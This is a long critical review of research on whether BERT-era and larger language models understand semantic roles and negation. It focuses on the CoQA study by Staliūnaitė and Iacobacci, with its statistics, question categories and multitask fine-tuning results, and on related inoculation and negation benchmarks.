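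Subjects are more often animate than objects, so a probe may learn to recognise subjects partly by their animacy. If BERT represents anything that chops as animate, the probe could label the onion a subject for that reason, even if BERT has no general representation of who does what to whom. BERT would still need word order to tell that the onion is the one chopping, so the finding about word order stands, but the case for general semantic roles is weaker.

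### Impossible events and unlikely ones

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) measured how much animacy helps models recognize the plausible sentence in a pair. The sentences in each pair differ only in who does what, and the researchers counted how often a model assigned the plausible one the higher probability. In 128 pairs, only one participant was animate, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In 129 pairs, both were animate, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

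| Participants | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | GPT-J | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animate, one inanimate | 95% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Both animate | 77% | 78% | 74% | 75% | 84% | 95% |

*Share of pairs in which the plausible sentence got the higher score, as Kauf and colleagues measured it.*

All five models did much worse when both participants were animate, but their scores of 74% to 84% were still well above chance. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe these models as telling the two orders apart only when one participant is inanimate.

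Kauf and colleagues also tested simpler programs, including one that scores how well each noun suits its role beside a given verb. It got 90% of pairs like the teacher and the laptop right but was at chance when both participants were animate, like the nanny and the boy. A transformer's success on the first kind is therefore weak evidence that it knows more than which nouns usually go with which verbs. The transformers' scores on the second kind are harder to explain by that knowledge alone.

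The two kinds of pair also differ in how implausible the swapped sentence is. A laptop cannot buy a teacher, but a boy could tutor his nanny. People's plausibility ratings for the two sentences in a pair differed about half as much for the animate pairs as for the others. The models' scores could have dropped because the animacy cue was gone or because the difference in plausibility was subtler. Kauf and colleagues found that animacy and properties of the individual words don't fully explain the drop.

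In the GPT-style models, scores on animate pairs rose steadily with size, but the largest model, MPT with 30 billion parameters, still scored 11 points below people. Instruction tuning trains a model further to follow requests. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), the tuned versions did about as well as the originals or slightly worse in all but one comparison, and the difference was most noticeable when both participants were animate.

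A word-prediction test has a right answer only when one event is likelier than the other, and then a model can find that answer from its knowledge of likely events instead of the sentence. Better materials cannot remove this limit. Kauf and colleagues included 134 pairs such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback", where the swapped event is just as plausible, and the models gave both orders similar scores, as they should. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided the problem by comparing models' internal representations of such reversible sentences. These representations reflected grammatical structure more than who did what. Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model a question about an implausible sentence.

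### Asking larger models who did it

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Animacy and plausibility both suggest "yes", so a model must use the grammar to answer "no". They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, all released in 2024 or 2025.

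The models answered most of these questions correctly when they had no second task. This is partly because Emura and Sugawara only used models that got at least 70% of the implausible sentences right, and left out sentence types on which a model scored below 80%. They mainly wanted to see how a second task affected the answers, so they inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and made the models solve the sums before answering.

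When it also had to solve the sums, GPT-4o made more errors on implausible sentences in four of the six sentence types. It often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Removing "was" and "by" leaves "The bartender blended the cocktail", which describes a sensible event in the usual word order, and Emura and Sugawara suggest that the model falls back on those words. o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar pattern, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. The other four models already did worse when the sums were present but could be ignored, so the extra text alone may explain their errors.

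People seem to make the same kind of mistake. The 14 participants whose data Emura and Sugawara kept were less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, by 2.5 points in ordinary reading and by 6.4 points when they also did sums. Emura and Sugawara considered the group too small for statistical tests.

Complicated grammar has a similar effect to the sums. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote sentences with one to six levels of nested clauses, such as the one-level "The cat that the dog chased meowed". They made implausible versions by giving each participant another's typical action, so that a mailman might prescribe medicine, and asked questions such as "Who startled the dog?" and "What did the dog do?"

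Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered these simple questions correctly for 99.2% of plausible one-level sentences and 95.4% of implausible ones. At six levels, its accuracy fell to 80.9% and 43.0%. Reasoning at length before answering raised the six-level scores to 94.6% and 91.9%, which removed most of the gap between plausible and implausible sentences. Reasoning did not narrow the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, which gained more from it on plausible sentences.

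The plausible and implausible sentences contain different nouns and verbs, so they are not minimal pairs, and some of the difference may come from the words. Six nested clauses are also far more than people write. Participants in a small pilot correctly answered only 39% of the questions about plausible three-level sentences. Claude's gap at one level was under four points even without reasoning, which is a more useful finding for ordinary text.

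Models also have trouble with some much shorter sentences. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that many models often misunderstood sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which one noun is the patient of two verbs with different agents. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Within each model family, more capable models always did better, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

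## Do question-answering scores drop when the answer depends on negation or on reordered roles?

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci fine-tuned RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT on the conversational questions of CoQA, then grouped the questions by the linguistic ability they seemed to need and scored each group. Scores drop clearly when the answer lies in a negated part of the text, but very little when the question puts the semantic roles in a different order from the text. The paper nevertheless describes the models as failing on both.

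### How people wrote the questions

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA* by pairing crowd workers and showing both the same passage. One worker asked questions, and the other highlighted the text that supported the answer, called the rationale, and edited it into a natural reply. If the questioner typed a word that was already in the passage, the software suggested rephrasing. These suggestions make it harder to find answers by matching words, and they probably also explain why many questions differ in grammatical form from the text they ask about.

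The full collection has about 8,400 passages, including children's stories, literature, school exams, news and Wikipedia articles. The questions average 5.5 words and often depend on previous ones. Some consist only of "Who?" or "Where?".

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci scored their models on CoQA's development set, which has 7,983 questions about 500 passages. Each question has four human answers, and F1 compares a model's answer with the closest ones. Reddy and colleagues scored the human answers against each other in the same way and got 89.8, so a model that reads as well as people do should score about 90 rather than 100.

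### How the models answered

All three models were the smaller "base" versions. Each received the passage, the last 64 tokens of the conversation and the new question. Each also had three classifiers: one predicted the start and end of the answer, one marked the rationale, and one decided whether the answer was a span of the passage, "yes", "no" or missing from the text. An extractive model needs the last classifier because about a fifth of CoQA's answers are "yes" or "no", which it usually cannot copy from the passage.

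RoBERTa scored 81.2 overall, BERT 76.9 and DistilBERT 66.6. Much better systems existed even in 2019. Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019) combined several models in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* and reached 90.7 on the official test set, where people score 88.8. The breakdown by category therefore describes small models of the BERT era and does not show how larger ones would do.

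### Answers under a negation

The negation category, NEG, contains the 436 questions whose answer lies within the scope of a negation cue in the passage. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci found them with a BERT-based model that detects cues and then marks the scope of each.

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci illustrate the problem with a shortened version of the story about the bottle that looked like a bird's belly. The more common mistake was to answer "a bird's belly" instead of "a bottle". A rarer mistake was to answer "not a bird's belly", which is true but useless, because the question already implies it. They attribute the second mistake to pragmatics, since it breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the situation requires. Both wrong answers score 0, because neither shares a word with "bottle".

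By the paper's own definition, this question should not be in NEG, because "a bottle" lies outside the scope of "not" and only the wrong answer lies inside it.

The negation also matters less in the full story than in the shortened one. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025), a study of how to detect false answers from language models, reprints most of the story. A bottle floats over the heads of a fish called Asta and his friends, and they look up and see it. His friend Sharkie asks what it is, and Asta says it looks like a bird's belly. They then swim closer and find that it isn't one. A model could skip the sentence with "not" and still have all the information it needs. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026), for example, still uses the story to check whether a model can answer questions about a text after compressing it.

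Another of the paper's examples depends much more on negation. The passage says that a name "did not describe a single political entity or a distinct population of people", and the question is whether it described a people group. To answer "no", a model has to process "not" and also apply it to the phrase after "or".

### Roles in the same or a different order

For the role categories, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci applied automatic semantic role labelling (SRL) to each question and to the passage sentence that contained the rationale. They put a question in SRL+ if the roles came in the same order in both (1,242 questions) and in SRL− if the order differed (3,175 questions).

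Their example of a different order is "Who led the Bolsheviks?":

| | Before the verb | Verb | After the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | the Bolsheviks (Arg1, patient) | led | by Lenin (Arg0, agent) |
| Question | Who (Arg0, agent) | led | the Bolsheviks (Arg1, patient) |

Because "who" comes before "led" in the question, a model that matched positions would pick the words before "led" in the passage and answer "the Bolsheviks", while a model that used the roles would answer "Lenin".

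But a model can also get "Lenin" without using roles. The question already mentions the Bolsheviks, so they are unlikely to be the answer, and the answer to a "who" question should be a person. Lenin is the only other candidate in the phrase. Ruling out this shortcut would take a minimal pair, with a second passage in which the Bolsheviks lead Lenin.

The passage contains the phrase "none of the Bolsheviks led by Lenin", and Lenin may well be in the scope of "none". If so, the question would also count as NEG, although a reader can tell who led the Bolsheviks without understanding "none".

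The remaining 3,566 questions belong to neither role category, presumably because the labeller had nothing to compare in questions without a verb, such as "Where?".

### The scores

| Category | Questions | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7,983 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
| NEG (answer under a negation) | 436 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| YES (answer is "yes") | 790 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
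| NO (answer is "no") | 682 | 85.9 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| SRL+ (roles in the same order) | 1,242 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 70.0 |
| SRL− (roles in a different order) | 3,175 | 80.7 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

*F1 scores on the CoQA development set, as Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci measured them.*

On NEG, the three models scored 8.0 to 9.9 points below their overall results. They also did worse when the answer was "no" than when it was "yes", by 3.6 points for RoBERTa, 8.0 for BERT and 10.7 for DistilBERT. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci take the two results together as a sign that the models do not interpret negation correctly.

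The difference between scores on "yes" and "no" questions is weaker evidence about negation than it looks. People find the two kinds of question equally easy, with scores of 95.6 and 95.7 in Reddy and colleagues' data, but an answer of "no" doesn't mean that the passage contains a negation. One question in the data, about a football league, is "Is it played outside?", and the passage describes the sport as "indoor American football". A model has to know that indoor games don't happen outside, but it doesn't have to interpret a "not".

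A preference for saying "yes" would also make a model score higher on "yes" questions than on "no" questions. Reddy and colleagues tested an older kind of network, without pretraining, that scored only 27.5 overall because it mostly gave common answers whatever the passage said. It still scored 9.4 points higher on "yes" questions (69.6) than on "no" questions (60.2).

The paper has a separate category for meanings reversed without an explicit negation, which consists of 185 questions whose rationale contains an antonym of a word in the question. BERT scored 2.1 points lower on these questions than it did overall, but RoBERTa and DistilBERT scored higher on them than they did overall. With so few questions, gaps of this size could easily be noise.

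### Is the role gap larger than chance?

The gap between SRL+ and SRL− is 2.8 points for RoBERTa, 2.1 for BERT and 4.2 for DistilBERT. Differences this small can arise by luck, because another sample of questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how large this luck typically is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test in which every answer is either right or wrong:

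SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For the difference between two separate groups of questions, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). BERT's numbers work out as follows:

- SRL+: √(0.785 × 0.215 / 1,242) = 0.0117, or 1.17 points
- SRL−: √(0.764 × 0.236 / 3,175) = 0.0075, or 0.75 points
- Difference: √(1.17² + 0.75²) = 1.39 points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap.

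| Model | SRL+ minus SRL− | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.26 | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| BERT | 2.1 | 1.39 | −0.6 to 4.8 |
| DistilBERT | 4.2 | 1.55 | 1.2 to 7.2 |

BERT's gap is compatible with no difference at all. RoBERTa's interval only just excludes zero, and DistilBERT's excludes it more comfortably.

These standard errors are rough. Miller notes that the formula tends to overstate the error when scores give partial credit, as F1 does. But it may also understate the error, because CoQA has about 16 questions per passage and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong together. When Miller corrected for this on two other reading tests, the standard error of a single score grew by a factor of 1.10 on one and 3.05 on the other. For a gap between two categories, the correction could raise or lower the standard error, because a hard passage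 can lower the scores of both. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The role categories are well above that size, but NEG isn't far above it.

The formula doesn't account for every source of chance variation. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci report one training run per model, and another run with a different random start would have given somewhat different scores. They also compared 14 categories, and the more categories a study compares, the more likely some are to differ by chance. All three gaps point the same way, but this adds little evidence because the models are closely related and answered the same questions.

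By the same calculation, the negation gap is about four standard errors for each model. The overall score includes the NEG questions, so the fairer comparison is with the other 7,547 questions. RoBERTa scores 8.8 points lower on NEG questions than on those, BERT 8.5 and DistilBERT 10.5, with standard errors of 2.2 to 2.4.

### Do the models fail on roles?

In the preprint, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci wrote that all three models "fail" on SRL− questions. The published version says they "fail more", which is accurate if it refers only to the measured scores. But its conclusion still says the models "mostly fail" on questions about compositional meaning, such as semantic roles and negation.

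The scores don't justify concluding that models fail when the answer depends on reordered roles. BERT scored 76.4 on SRL− questions, half a point below its overall score, and a model that failed most of them could not average that high. In the same paper, the three models did fail on questions whose answer is a number from one to five, scoring between 36.8 and 41.9, because these questions often require counting things in the passage and an extractive model can only copy from it.

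It's also doubtful that SRL− questions are unusually hard. If no question belongs to both role categories, the table is enough to work out the average score on the 3,566 questions in neither. For BERT:

(7,983 × 76.9 − 1,242 × 78.5 − 3,175 × 76.4) / 3,566 ≈ 76.8

BERT scores almost the same on these leftover questions as on SRL−, where it gets 76.4. RoBERTa gets about 80.8 on the leftover questions and 80.7 on SRL−, and DistilBERT gets 66.1 and 65.8. So SRL− questions are about as hard as ordinary ones, and the small gap between SRL+ and SRL− exists because SRL+ questions are a little easier. The models may be able to use word order when it matches, as Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci suggest, but SRL+ questions could also be simpler in other ways.

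### What else differs between the categories

Construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, is a concern here because the categories differ in more than negation and word order.

The Bolsheviks example uses a passive, but active questions can also fall in SRL−. If a passage says "Ana bought a lamp" and the question is "What did Ana buy?", the patient, "what", comes first, so the order differs from the passage. English normally forms questions about objects this way, and CoQA's training set must contain thousands of them. "Who bought a lamp?" keeps the order and would belong to SRL+. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between asking about the agent and asking about the patient. If the models had serious trouble only with passives, the ordinary questions in SRL− could hide it in the average.

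The paper also doesn't match the categories for length or difficulty, which matters most for negation because the gap there is real. Answers under a negation may simply be longer or harder to phrase, which lowers F1 even when the reader has understood the text. On CoQA, people scored 92.2 on questions whose answer is a name and 80.8 on the "other" type, a difference of 11.4 points that could arise without any misunderstanding.

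Answer types are unlikely to explain the whole negation gap. The best model in Reddy and colleagues' study scored 17.9 points higher on names than on "other" answers. If BERT had a similar difference, about 47% of NEG questions would have to switch from names to "other" answers to produce an 8.5-point gap. That seems implausible, since "other" answers make up only 18% of CoQA. Differences in sentence length or passage complexity could still contribute.

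### Can a model answer without "not"?

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on CoQA, removed information from the passages and measured how many points its score dropped. If the model still answers a question correctly after the word "not" is removed, the question did not require it to read that word.

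Replacing 15 logical words, including "not", "no", "nor" and "if", with a placeholder lowered BERT-large's score from 77.4 to 76.7. NEG questions make up 5.5% of the development set, so even if they accounted for the entire loss, their average would fall by only about 13 points. BERT-base scored 68.9 on NEG questions. If BERT-large does about as well, it must answer most of the NEG questions it gets right without needing those words.

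This comparison is limited because its list of 15 words leaves out "never", "none" and negative affixes, and because the placeholder reveals that a word is missing, and the model may sometimes be able to guess it. Sugawara and colleagues also stress that their method only concerns questions the model already gets right, so it cannot show why BERT gets the remaining NEG questions wrong. Ignoring "not" may well be one of the reasons.

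They ran similar tests that bear on roles. When they shuffled the words within each sentence of the passages, the score fell to 53.0, but a model also trained on shuffled passages scored 68.3. In another test they deleted all function words (small grammatical words such as "not", and the "was" and "by" that mark a passive), and a model trained that way scored 71.0. Most of the score on CoQA evidently doesn't depend on knowing who did what to whom, since the model can find the right sentence and pick out a phrase of the right type.

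BERT's score of 76.4 on SRL− is therefore poor evidence of whether the model uses roles or fails on them.

### When BERT's relatives sort the questions

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci relied on software to decide which questions belong to which category, and both programs were themselves fine-tuned versions of BERT.

The negation detector follows the design of *NegBERT* (Khandelwal and Sawant, 2019). Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci trained it on the Conan Doyle stories from Morante and Blanco's competition and reproduced the published results there, including a score of about 92 for finding scopes. But CoQA also contains news, exam texts and Wikipedia articles. When Khandelwal and Sawant trained the detector on the stories and tested it on biomedical texts and product reviews, its scope scores fell to 72–75, even with the cues provided. For finding cues, it scored 73–77 on biomedical texts and only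 37 on product reviews, which Khandelwal and Sawant attribute to different annotation rules and unfamiliar cues. The detector may do better on CoQA's literary passages, which probably resemble the stories.

The role labeller follows Shi and Lin (2019), *Simple BERT Models for Relation Extraction and Semantic Role Labeling*. It scores 86 to 89 on the kinds of text it was trained on and 81 to 82 on other text. Comparing the order of roles in the passage and the question requires at least two correct labels in each. If each label were right 82% of the time and errors were independent, all four would be right 45% of the time. This estimate overstates the problem, because errors tend to occur together and many would not change the order.

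If the sorting errors are random, they make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a fraction a of the SRL+ questions really belongs in SRL−, and a fraction b of the SRL− questions really belongs in SRL+. Then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

If 20% of the questions in each category were missorted, BERT's measured gap of 2.1 points would mean a true gap of 3.5, and DistilBERT's 4.2 would mean a true gap of 7. So the small differences in the table don't prove that reordered roles cause no trouble, because sorting errors could have reduced the measured gaps.

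Systematic labelling errors could distort the gap in either direction. A long, complicated sentence may confuse both the labeller and the model that answers the question. If the labeller's mistakes tend to put such sentences into SRL−, that category will look harder for reasons unrelated to roles. If the negation detector misses an unusual cue that BERT would also have missed, the question never enters NEG, and the models look better at negation than they are. Using a detector from a different family or having people check a sample of the labels would make such shared mistakes less likely. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci report neither, and they then retrain the models with the same automatic labels.

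Anyone with the list of 436 NEG questions could calculate how well people do on them, because every question in the development set already has four human answers. If people also scored 8 points lower on these questions than on the rest of CoQA, we would learn little about BERT from the negation gap. If they scored about 90 as usual, the case that negation is the problem would be stronger.

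## If extra training on negation or roles raises the score, did the model lack that knowledge?

Low scores on negated answers don't show why a model gets them wrong. To find the cause, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci trained the same three models on negation and semantic roles and tested them on CoQA again. They reasoned that if a model does badly on questions that need a skill, then improves after explicit training in it, the improvement is evidence that the model had no representation of that skill before.

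### Extra labels during fine-tuning

They used multitask learning, which trains a network on more than one task at once. While learning to answer CoQA questions, the model also had to label every token. In the negation version, the label was 1 for a token inside the scope of a negation and 0 for any other token. In the role version, the label was the semantic role or roles the token belonged to. The labels came from the same two programs that had sorted the questions into categories.

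Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The extra task adds its own loss to the total:

loss = ½ × loss(answer start) + ½ × loss(answer end) + loss(rationale) + α × loss(extra labels)

The weight α sets how much the extra labels count. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci used values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 but don't explain how they chose between them. If they kept whichever did best on the development set, the gains they report on that set are slightly too high. They also tried giving the models the labels as additional input, which helped little. The multitask version is more practical because nobody has to label new texts before running the model on them.

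The effect of the negation or role labels in these experiments is the difference in score from "base#", not from the original model. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci made base# by adding five classifiers for counting questions, one for each answer from one to five. The versions with negation or role labels also have these classifiers, which by themselves changed scores on questions unrelated to counting. For example, they raised BERT's score on questions with the answer "no" from 77.3 to 80.2.

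| Model | Version | Overall | NEG | SRL− | SRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | base# | 82.1 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| | with negation labels | 81.7 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| | with role labels | 82.2 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| BERT | base# | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| | with negation labels | 77.0 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| | with role labels | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| DistilBERT | base# | 66.9 | 58.0 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
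| | with negation labels | 65.3 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| | with role labels | 65.8 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

*F1 scores on the CoQA development set, as Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci measured them.*

Training with negation labels raised BERT's NEG score by 10 points but barely changed the other two models' scores. BERT's gain is probably real, because its NEG score varied by only 3.5 points, from 66.2 to 69.7, across the six other ways Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci trained it, which included adding labels for sentiment or for the order of the conversation.

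BERT's overall score rose by only 0.1 points, partly because few questions are in NEG. A 10-point gain on NEG should still have added about half a point overall, so BERT's average on all other questions fell from about 77.3 to 76.8.

### A strange result for roles

Role labels raised BERT's score on SRL− by 2.9 points but lowered it by 3.8 on SRL+, where the roles come in the same order in the question as in the passage. If BERT had simply learned to use semantic roles, it should not have lost points on SRL+. At face value, these results suggest that BERT came to rely less on matching word order, which helped on SRL− and hurt on SRL+.

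Another possible explanation is that the two scores in this row were swapped by mistake. In the other seven BERT rows of the published table, SRL− is lower than SRL+, but here it is higher. If the scores were swapped, the true ones would be 75.8 on SRL− and 78.6 on SRL+. Both would fall within the range of the other single BERT models, and the gain from role labels would shrink to 0.1. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, so the role result is weak evidence for any conclusion.

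### The 42-point gain and the ensembles

In their abstract, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci report gains of up to 42.1 points on the hardest kinds of question. The largest gain was RoBERTa's on the 128 counting questions, where its score rose from 40.1 to 82.2. The counting classifiers alone account for 28.7 of those points, so the gain is weak evidence about RoBERTa's grasp of meaning and doesn't measure how it handles negation or roles.

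The score of 82.2 belongs to an ensemble, which runs all the versions of a model and uses whichever answer has the highest confidence. The ensemble scores for RoBERTa and DistilBERT look wrong:

- RoBERTa's scores are nearly flat across the 14 categories, from 81.7 to 83.3, although the single models ranged from the high 60s on counting questions to about 90 on "yes" questions.
- On "yes" questions, every RoBERTa version in the ensemble scored at least 88.6, but the ensemble scored 81.7. DistilBERT's versions scored at least 80.2 and its ensemble 64.9.
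- Both ensembles have an overall score above their score in every single category.

The overall score could exceed every category score if some questions belong to no category. However, 6,817 of the 7,983 questions are in a single category, for questions whose answer comes later in the passage than the previous answer. RoBERTa's ensemble scored 82.6 on these and 83.9 overall, so it would need about 91 on the remaining 1,166, where base# scored about 80. That would be slightly above the human score on CoQA. The same calculation for DistilBERT gives a rise from 64 to about 87 on the remaining questions.

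Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci don't comment on any of this. An error in assigning the ensembles' answers to categories would explain the flat scores, but not why the overall score is higher than all of them. The suspicious row matters because they rely on it to argue that RoBERTa improves much on NEG only when an ensemble combines several kinds of linguistic information. BERT's ensemble has a normal spread of scores and got only 70.8 on NEG, so choosing the most confident answer lost most of what the negation labels had gained.

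### What a higher score can mean

BERT's 10-point gain on NEG is the strongest evidence that a model lacked the knowledge before extra training, but the gain has more than one possible explanation. BERT may have learned to recognise negation scope for the first time. Or it may have already represented scope, as earlier work cited by Kletz and colleagues suggests, and the extra labels only trained the answer classifier to use that information.

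The labels may also have taught BERT a shortcut. If it learned to recognise text inside a negation scope and favour that text when choosing an answer, it would score higher on NEG without understanding what negation does. It would also answer "a bird's belly" more often in the story about the bottle, but that mistake would not lower the NEG score because the question isn't in NEG. The half-point fall on all other questions fits this explanation but is too small to confirm it.

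Scores on "yes" and "no" questions leave the same doubt. After extra training with negation labels, BERT gained 0.8 points on "no" questions and lost 1.8 on "yes" questions. It may be treating signs of negation as a reason to answer "no". In one example, the passage mentions "Tolstoy's disagreement with state-backed religion" and the question is whether Tolstoy agreed with the state's view. BERT answered "yes" before the extra training and "no" after it. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci conclude that it now recognises the negative prefix in "disagreement". To test whether it uses the prefix correctly, they would also have to ask whether Tolstoy disagreed with the state, where the correct answer is "yes".

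Some gains also don't fit the inference that a model lacked the knowledge its extra training targeted. BERT's score on questions about surprising names rose most after training on negation, from 72.6 to 76.5, and rose only to 73.7 after training on examples made specifically to help with surprising names. RoBERTa's best single-model score on NEG, 74.3, came from training on labels that mark which text follows the previous answer, so the same inference would attribute its trouble with negation to a lack of knowledge about the order of a conversation.

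A failure to improve is just as ambiguous. RoBERTa may already have known what the negation labels could teach, or the labels may have been too inaccurate or had too little weight in the loss to help. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci doubt that RoBERTa already had the knowledge, since it makes many of the same mistakes as BERT. But they don't report how well any model learned to predict the labels, so a reader can't tell whether a model failed to learn negation scope or learned it and got no benefit.

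### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a more careful way to interpret such experiments. They start with a model that does well on an ordinary test but badly on a challenge set, a test built to expose a weakness. They then fine-tune the model on a small number of examples from the challenge set and measure both scores again.

If the model does well on both the ordinary and challenge tests after the extra training, Liu and colleagues attribute its earlier failure to the original training data, which probably had too few examples of the problem. If the challenge score doesn't change, they attribute the failure to the model. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for example because one contains a shortcut that fails on the other.

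Liu and colleagues therefore interpret a quick improvement in nearly the opposite way to Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci. Both would agree that the fine-tuned model was not handling negation properly, but Liu and colleagues would say that its training data had given it too little reason to, whereas Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci would say that pretraining had not given it the knowledge.

Liu and colleagues tried their method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They used two networks older than BERT. On a challenge set for negation, extra training on only 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one network's ordinary and challenge scores.

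But this challenge set hardly tests negation. It adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer. A network can therefore solve it by learning to ignore "not", a habit that other researchers want to remove.

A challenge set for numbers had a similar flaw. Fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the gap there too, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about phrases such as "more than" correctly answered 82% of the examples. The ordinary score also fell, which they treat as a warning sign.

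Inoculation has the same weakness in question answering. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 400 passages with a misleading sentence added, which closed about 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary passages. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could have learned to skip the end of the passage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses this problem and looks for better ways to choose the examples.

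### Semantic fragments

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, used the same method on BERT. A semantic fragment is a small, artificial set of sentences that follow fixed logical rules, so a program can generate thousands of examples with reliable labels. They built eight fragments. Six cover basic logic, including one for negation, and two cover replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. In the negation fragment, "Dave has only visited Israel" contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel", implies "Dave didn't visit Russia", and leaves open whether Bill visited Israel.

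BERT had been fine-tuned on more than 900,000 ordinary inference examples, but it averaged only 47.3% on the logic fragments, where always giving the most common label would score 34.6%. After further training on up to 3,000 examples from each fragment, it averaged 98.0% and lost only 1.3 points on the ordinary test. The test examples used names of people and places that were absent from training, so BERT had not memorised the answers. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the low initial score was due to the original training data.

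However, the fragments may not teach much about negation. In the templates that Richardson and colleagues print for the negation fragment, the second sentence always contains "didn't". A model can therefore ignore that word and only check whether the person and place match those in the first sentence. Richardson and colleagues leave open whether models can generalise beyond such narrow fragments.

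### When the model learns too simple a rule

Later studies tested what models had learned from a small amount of training on negation. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used the fact that "not" reverses the direction of inference between specific and general words. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but "they are not holding plants" implies "they are not holding flowers".

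BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary inference examples, got 94.4% of the affirmative cases right and 2.2% of the negated ones, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. The ordinary training data had only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT further on negated cases and tested it on negated cases with different words. Its score on negated cases rose to 90.0%, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed (90.8% before, 90.5% after).

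A simple program that averages word vectors, ignoring their order, did even better on the negated cases, scoring 95.5%. Because all of those cases were negated, a model could succeed by reversing its usual answer every time. The simple program probably did something like this, since its score on the ordinary test fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. BERT's score on the ordinary test did not fall, which suggests a more selective rule, but the negated cases alone are not enough to tell which rule it learned.

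*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer answer for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. It uses sentences with up to two negations, some of which don't affect the inference.

| Negations that affect the inference | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no "not" in the sentence) | The cowboy fell off a horse | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| None (one "not" elsewhere) | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 86.0% | 87.5% |
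| One | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Two | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 91.0% | 8.9% |

*DeBERTa's accuracy before and after extra fine-tuning on Geiger and colleagues' examples, as She and colleagues measured it.*

Two negations cancel out, so DeBERTa at first got the right answer by ignoring both. After the extra training, it reversed the inference only once and got the answer wrong, which a model with a full grasp of negation would not do. The rule it learned is still better than reacting to any "not", because DeBERTa mostly ignored a "not" in another part of the sentence. When She and colleagues added examples of all these kinds to the training data, DeBERTa scored 100% on every kind.

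Larger models can also learn rules that are too simple. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated about 380,000 true and false statements, such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". When they fine-tuned Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, on negated statements alone, it scored about 96% on new negated statements and 4.5% on affirmative ones. It had apparently learned to call facts false, whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

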